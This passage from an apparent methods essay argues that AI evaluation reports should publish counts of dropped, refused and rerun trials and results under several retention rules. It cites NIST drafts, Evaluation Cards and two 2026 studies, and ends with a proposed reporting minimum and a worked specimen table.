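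Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which reviews the draft practice by practice, quotes the draft's advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results" and supports releasing transcripts. A reader with complete item-level results and transcripts could count the dropped trials. But an evaluator could follow the advice and publish item-level results only for the trials that entered the analysis. The practices are voluntary, so the draft does not require evaluators to report exclusion counts, reasons for exclusion or results under other retention rules. Neither the announcement nor the comment mentions a recommendation to report them.

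The comment also notes that the Princeton researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Almost every agent then scored better at predicting its own success.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published *Best Practice* in July 2026. The Network advises evaluators to keep full logs, including those of any AI judge, and to tag each run so that nobody mistakes a debugging run for a final one. It also advises them to read the transcripts of failed runs, sort the failures into categories, and consider rerunning the affected part of the evaluation.

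Those logs and categories would supply most of the information for a table of dropped trials. But the International Network does not ask evaluators to publish the number of trials in each category, the reasons for excluding them, or results under another retention rule. Rerunning trials can also hide how many were originally lost. For example, if a system refuses half its trials at random and the evaluator reruns every refusal once, the final data will show a refusal rate of only 25%.

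*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record that combines information about the benchmark, the run and the AI model. It describes the record as permissive, so evaluators can leave fields blank. None of the item groups in its framework mentions exclusions or retention rules, although one for differences between runs and analyses could include them. The card's reproducibility check covers settings such as temperature and the token limit. A card can therefore record the token limit without recording how many trials reached it.

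Evaluators often leave out even these basic settings. Across more than 100,000 published results, Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one. When a developer and an outside party both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers filled in none of the fields and the outside parties filled in 16.6%.

Clinical researchers have a stricter convention, the CONSORT guideline, which calls for reports of randomised trials to include a participant flow diagram. For each treatment group, the diagram shows how many people the researchers assigned, how many they lost or excluded and why, and how many they analysed. Readers can then see whether one group lost more people than another.

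A table would suit AI evaluations better than a diagram, because a diagram of 20 systems under two conditions would need 40 branches. The table would also need the numbers of reruns, passes and failures, which the CONSORT diagram lacks. Reruns matter because an evaluator can repeat a failed trial more easily than a doctor can recover a lost patient. Passes and failures matter because the effect of dropping trials on a slope depends on both.

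### Two studies that account for lost trials

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, tested whether AI judges give the same response when they receive the same request twice. In the two main campaigns they logged 52,988 attempted requests. Of these, 52,574 received a response, 413 failed in transit, and one stopped without a recorded outcome.

A separate register lists all 11 exclusion events in the study, with what happened, what Zhu and Zhang did with the data, and what restrictions still apply. In one case, half of the 80 tasks had produced duplicate candidate solutions, so Zhu and Zhang excluded the whole round and started again with new tasks. In another, a setting had failed to reach the provider, and all 100 responses hit the token limit. None was usable, although a count of responses would have shown no missing data. Zhu and Zhang keep the excluded data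 in the archive and their cost in the accounts, but leave the data out of every denominator.

Zhu and Zhang also report one result under two retention rules. DeepSeek answered one of 100 test requests in the wrong format in all ten rounds. The median agreement between rounds on the same day was 0.879 without that request and 0.870 with it counted as a disagreement.

The register is organised by event, which suits a study of judges' stability. But a report that estimates a slope variance should give the same information for each system and condition.

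*Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how to decide beforehand what counts as missing. The protocol plans 47,520 runs to compare three AI models on 240 problems in eight languages, with three token budgets. Zhu and Wang have not yet reported results.

Under the protocol, a run has an outcome once the software starts checking the content of the request. Each outcome belongs to exactly one category, such as correct, incorrect, malformed, timed out or rejected under a content policy. If two categories could apply, a fixed order of precedence decides. Every category except a verified correct answer is a failure. A run counts as missing data only if a technical fault occurs before the content check and is demonstrably unrelated to the condition. The researchers may replace such a run once.

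The same text takes more tokens in some languages than in others, so runs in those languages are likely to reach a token limit more often. The size of this difference depends on the model's tokenizer, so deleting truncated runs could change the language effect by a different amount for each model.

Time and energy measurements can be missing even when a run has finished. Zhu and Wang use worst-case bounds for the missing values and make an efficiency claim only if it holds at every extreme those values could take.

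### A reporting minimum

Any evaluation that reports a slope variance should publish at least the following:

1. The number of trials started, kept and dropped for each system under each condition. The table should split dropped trials by reason and kept trials into passes and failures, and count reruns separately.
2. The target quantity, the primary retention rule, and the date on which the evaluator fixed the rule, including whether any results were already in.
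3. The full formula of the statistical model, with the coding and centre of the condition, any priors, and the fitting method.
4. The slope SD, the intercept SD and their correlation under each named rule, with 95% intervals and the numbers of systems and trials.
5. The change in slope SD between the primary rule and each alternative, with its own interval.
6. A data file with one row for every trial started, giving the system, condition, item, run number, outcome and reason code.

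For most evaluations, the named rules can be the five described earlier.

In the notation of the R package lme4, the formula might be `pass ~ wording + (1 + wording | system) + (1 | item)`. If the evaluator codes wording as a number and replaces the single bar before `system` with a double bar, the regression fixes the correlation between intercepts and slopes at zero. The phrase "a mixed-effects model with random slopes" would describe both versions. According to NIST, AI 800-3, by Keller and colleagues, makes the related argument that evaluations are more statistically valid when evaluators explicitly adopt a statistical model.

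Each trial should have a single reason code, or the counts will not add up. When more than one code applies, a fixed order of precedence should determine which is used. For example, a run that loops until it reaches the token limit often has no readable answer. If the evaluator codes such runs as truncated for one system and unreadable for another, a rule that drops truncated runs will treat the two systems differently even when they behave alike.

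Reason codes can also be wrong. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), warns that an AI judge may make systematic mistakes when counting refusals, and suggests human spot checks. These checks should cover every system and condition, because a judge that misses one system's style of refusal could distort that system's slope.

### A completed specimen

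The first worked example, in which four systems refuse 0%, 10%, 30% and 50% of trials under a sensitive wording, can illustrate such a report. Suppose each system attempts 1,000 items once under each wording. The evaluator chose success in deployment as the target before the first trial, so refusals count as failures under the primary rule. There were no truncated runs, unreadable answers or reruns.

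| System | Wording | Started | Refused | Passed | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four | Neutral | 1,000 | 0 | 600 | 400 |
| 1 | Sensitive | 1,000 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | Sensitive | 1,000 | 100 | 450 | 450 |
| 3 | Sensitive | 1,000 | 300 | 350 | 350 |
| 4 | Sensitive | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 250 |

If the regression recovers the SDs calculated earlier, the results are:

| Retention rule | Systems | Trials | Average effect | Slope SD (95% interval) | Intercept SD (95% interval) | Correlation |
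|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals as failures (primary) | 4 | 8,000 | −0.89 | 0.49 (0.26 to 1.84) | 0.24 (0.13 to 0.92) | 1.00 |
| Refusals dropped | 4 | 7,100 | −0.41 | 0 (0 to 0.35) | 0 (0 to 0.18) | undefined |
| Change | | −900 | +0.48 | −0.49 (−0.58 to −0.10) | −0.24 (−0.29 to −0.05) | |

The intervals in the first two rows come from the chi-squared method used earlier for 5 to 30 systems. The intervals for the change come from resampling the four systems in all 256 possible ways, which ignores the much smaller noise from items. A full report would also give intervals for the average effects.

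A reader would see that all 900 refusals occurred under the sensitive wording and that more than half came from one system. The slopes could therefore depend heavily on how the evaluator treats refusals, and the second table shows that they do.

Someone choosing a system to deploy would use the primary rule, where the slope SD is 0.49 and the wording could easily change the ranking. A researcher studying answer quality would look at the second row, where the estimated slopes are identical because the systems differ only in how often they refuse.

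The two intervals for the slope SD overlap, but the interval for the change excludes zero. That interval is rough because it rests on only four systems. Under the second rule, the upper limit for the slope SD is 0.35, so four systems are too few to rule out fairly large real differences in how the wording affects answers.

All four systems perform identically under the neutral wording, so each system's intercept and slope both depend entirely on its result under the sensitive wording. The correlation of 1 between the two therefore does not show that strong systems cope better with sensitive wording in general.

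The report must include pass counts as well as refusal counts. The two worked examples have the same refusal counts, but dropping refusals lowers the slope SD in the first and raises it in the second.

### Cost, confidentiality and favourable rules

Refitting the regression takes computing time but no further calls to the AI systems. If one fit takes ten seconds, 2,000 bootstrap resamples under five rules take about 28 hours on one processor core, or under two hours on sixteen. Bayesian fits can be much slower, so an evaluator who uses them could calculate the interval for the change under just one alternative rule, chosen beforehand.

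Evaluators have limited time. Reuel and colleagues note that documentation filled in by hand has not been widely adopted. Evaluation software could instead record a reason code whenever a trial ends and produce the table of counts automatically. ISED Canada argues that disclosure should be proportionate to a system's potential impact and risk. A small academic comparison of prompt formats might therefore publish the counts and the refits, and leave the bootstrap to readers who have the data file.

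Confidentiality is a stronger objection to publishing full logs than to publishing the minimum. Full logs can reveal ways around a system's safeguards, or test questions that developers might then use in training. The trial-level file doesn't have to include prompts or responses, and the evaluator can replace item names with random numbers. In a misuse test, the evaluator may also need to replace the condition names, because a table showing which wording avoids refusals could help an attacker.

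Without the logs, readers have to trust the reason codes. Zhu and Zhang reduce the problem by publishing their derived data and code while restricting access to the raw responses. They also publish a digital fingerprint of every restricted file, so anyone who later gains access can check that the file has not changed. An outside auditor could check a sample of reason codes in the same way. ISED Canada likewise suggests sharing more with trusted bodies than with the public.

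The most serious concern is that having several retention rules lets an evaluator choose among results. A developer promoting a prompt format as fair would prefer the slope SD of 0 in the specimen, while a researcher looking for prompt sensitivity would prefer 0.49. Zhu and Zhang show how large this freedom can be. They repeated 100 ranking requests and got an identical ranking in 78% of cases, the same first choice in 95%, and the same order for 98.6% of pairs. The judge failed because they had set the passing threshold in advance at identical rankings in at least 99% of cases.

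Fixing the primary rule beforehand removes most of this freedom, but an evaluator may already know from earlier tests which rule is likely to give a favourable result. Publishing the results under every named rule lets readers see how much the choice mattered. If the rule has to change after the results are in, for example because reviewers discover an unexpected form of cheating, the evaluator should give the date and the reason, and keep the original result in the table. Zhu and Zhang disclosed that they had fixed one stage of their plan only after seeing two development results, and do not describe that campaign as fully preregistered.

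### When a short statement is enough

An evaluator who reports only average scores and makes no claim about how much a condition's effect differs between systems can leave out the variance comparison. The counts of dropped trials are still useful, because dropped trials can bias averages too.

A short statement can also be enough when the lost trials could barely change any slope. Suppose that eight systems each attempt 1,000 trials under each of two wordings, pass about half of them, and lose at most five under either wording. If all five lost trials would have passed, or all would have failed, including them would change the log-odds under that wording by only about 0.01. Each slope, and therefore the SD of the slopes, could change by at most about 0.02. The evaluator could write: "Server faults removed 41 of 16,000 trials, at most five from any system under either wording. Including them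 would change the slope SD by at most about 0.02, whatever their outcomes."

The evaluator should report the full comparison as well as the share of trials lost, because losing even a small share can matter. Suppose a system passes 975 trials, fails 20 and loses five, or 0.5% of the total. If those five would have failed, including them would lower its log-odds by 0.22, which is large enough to matter for many slope SDs.
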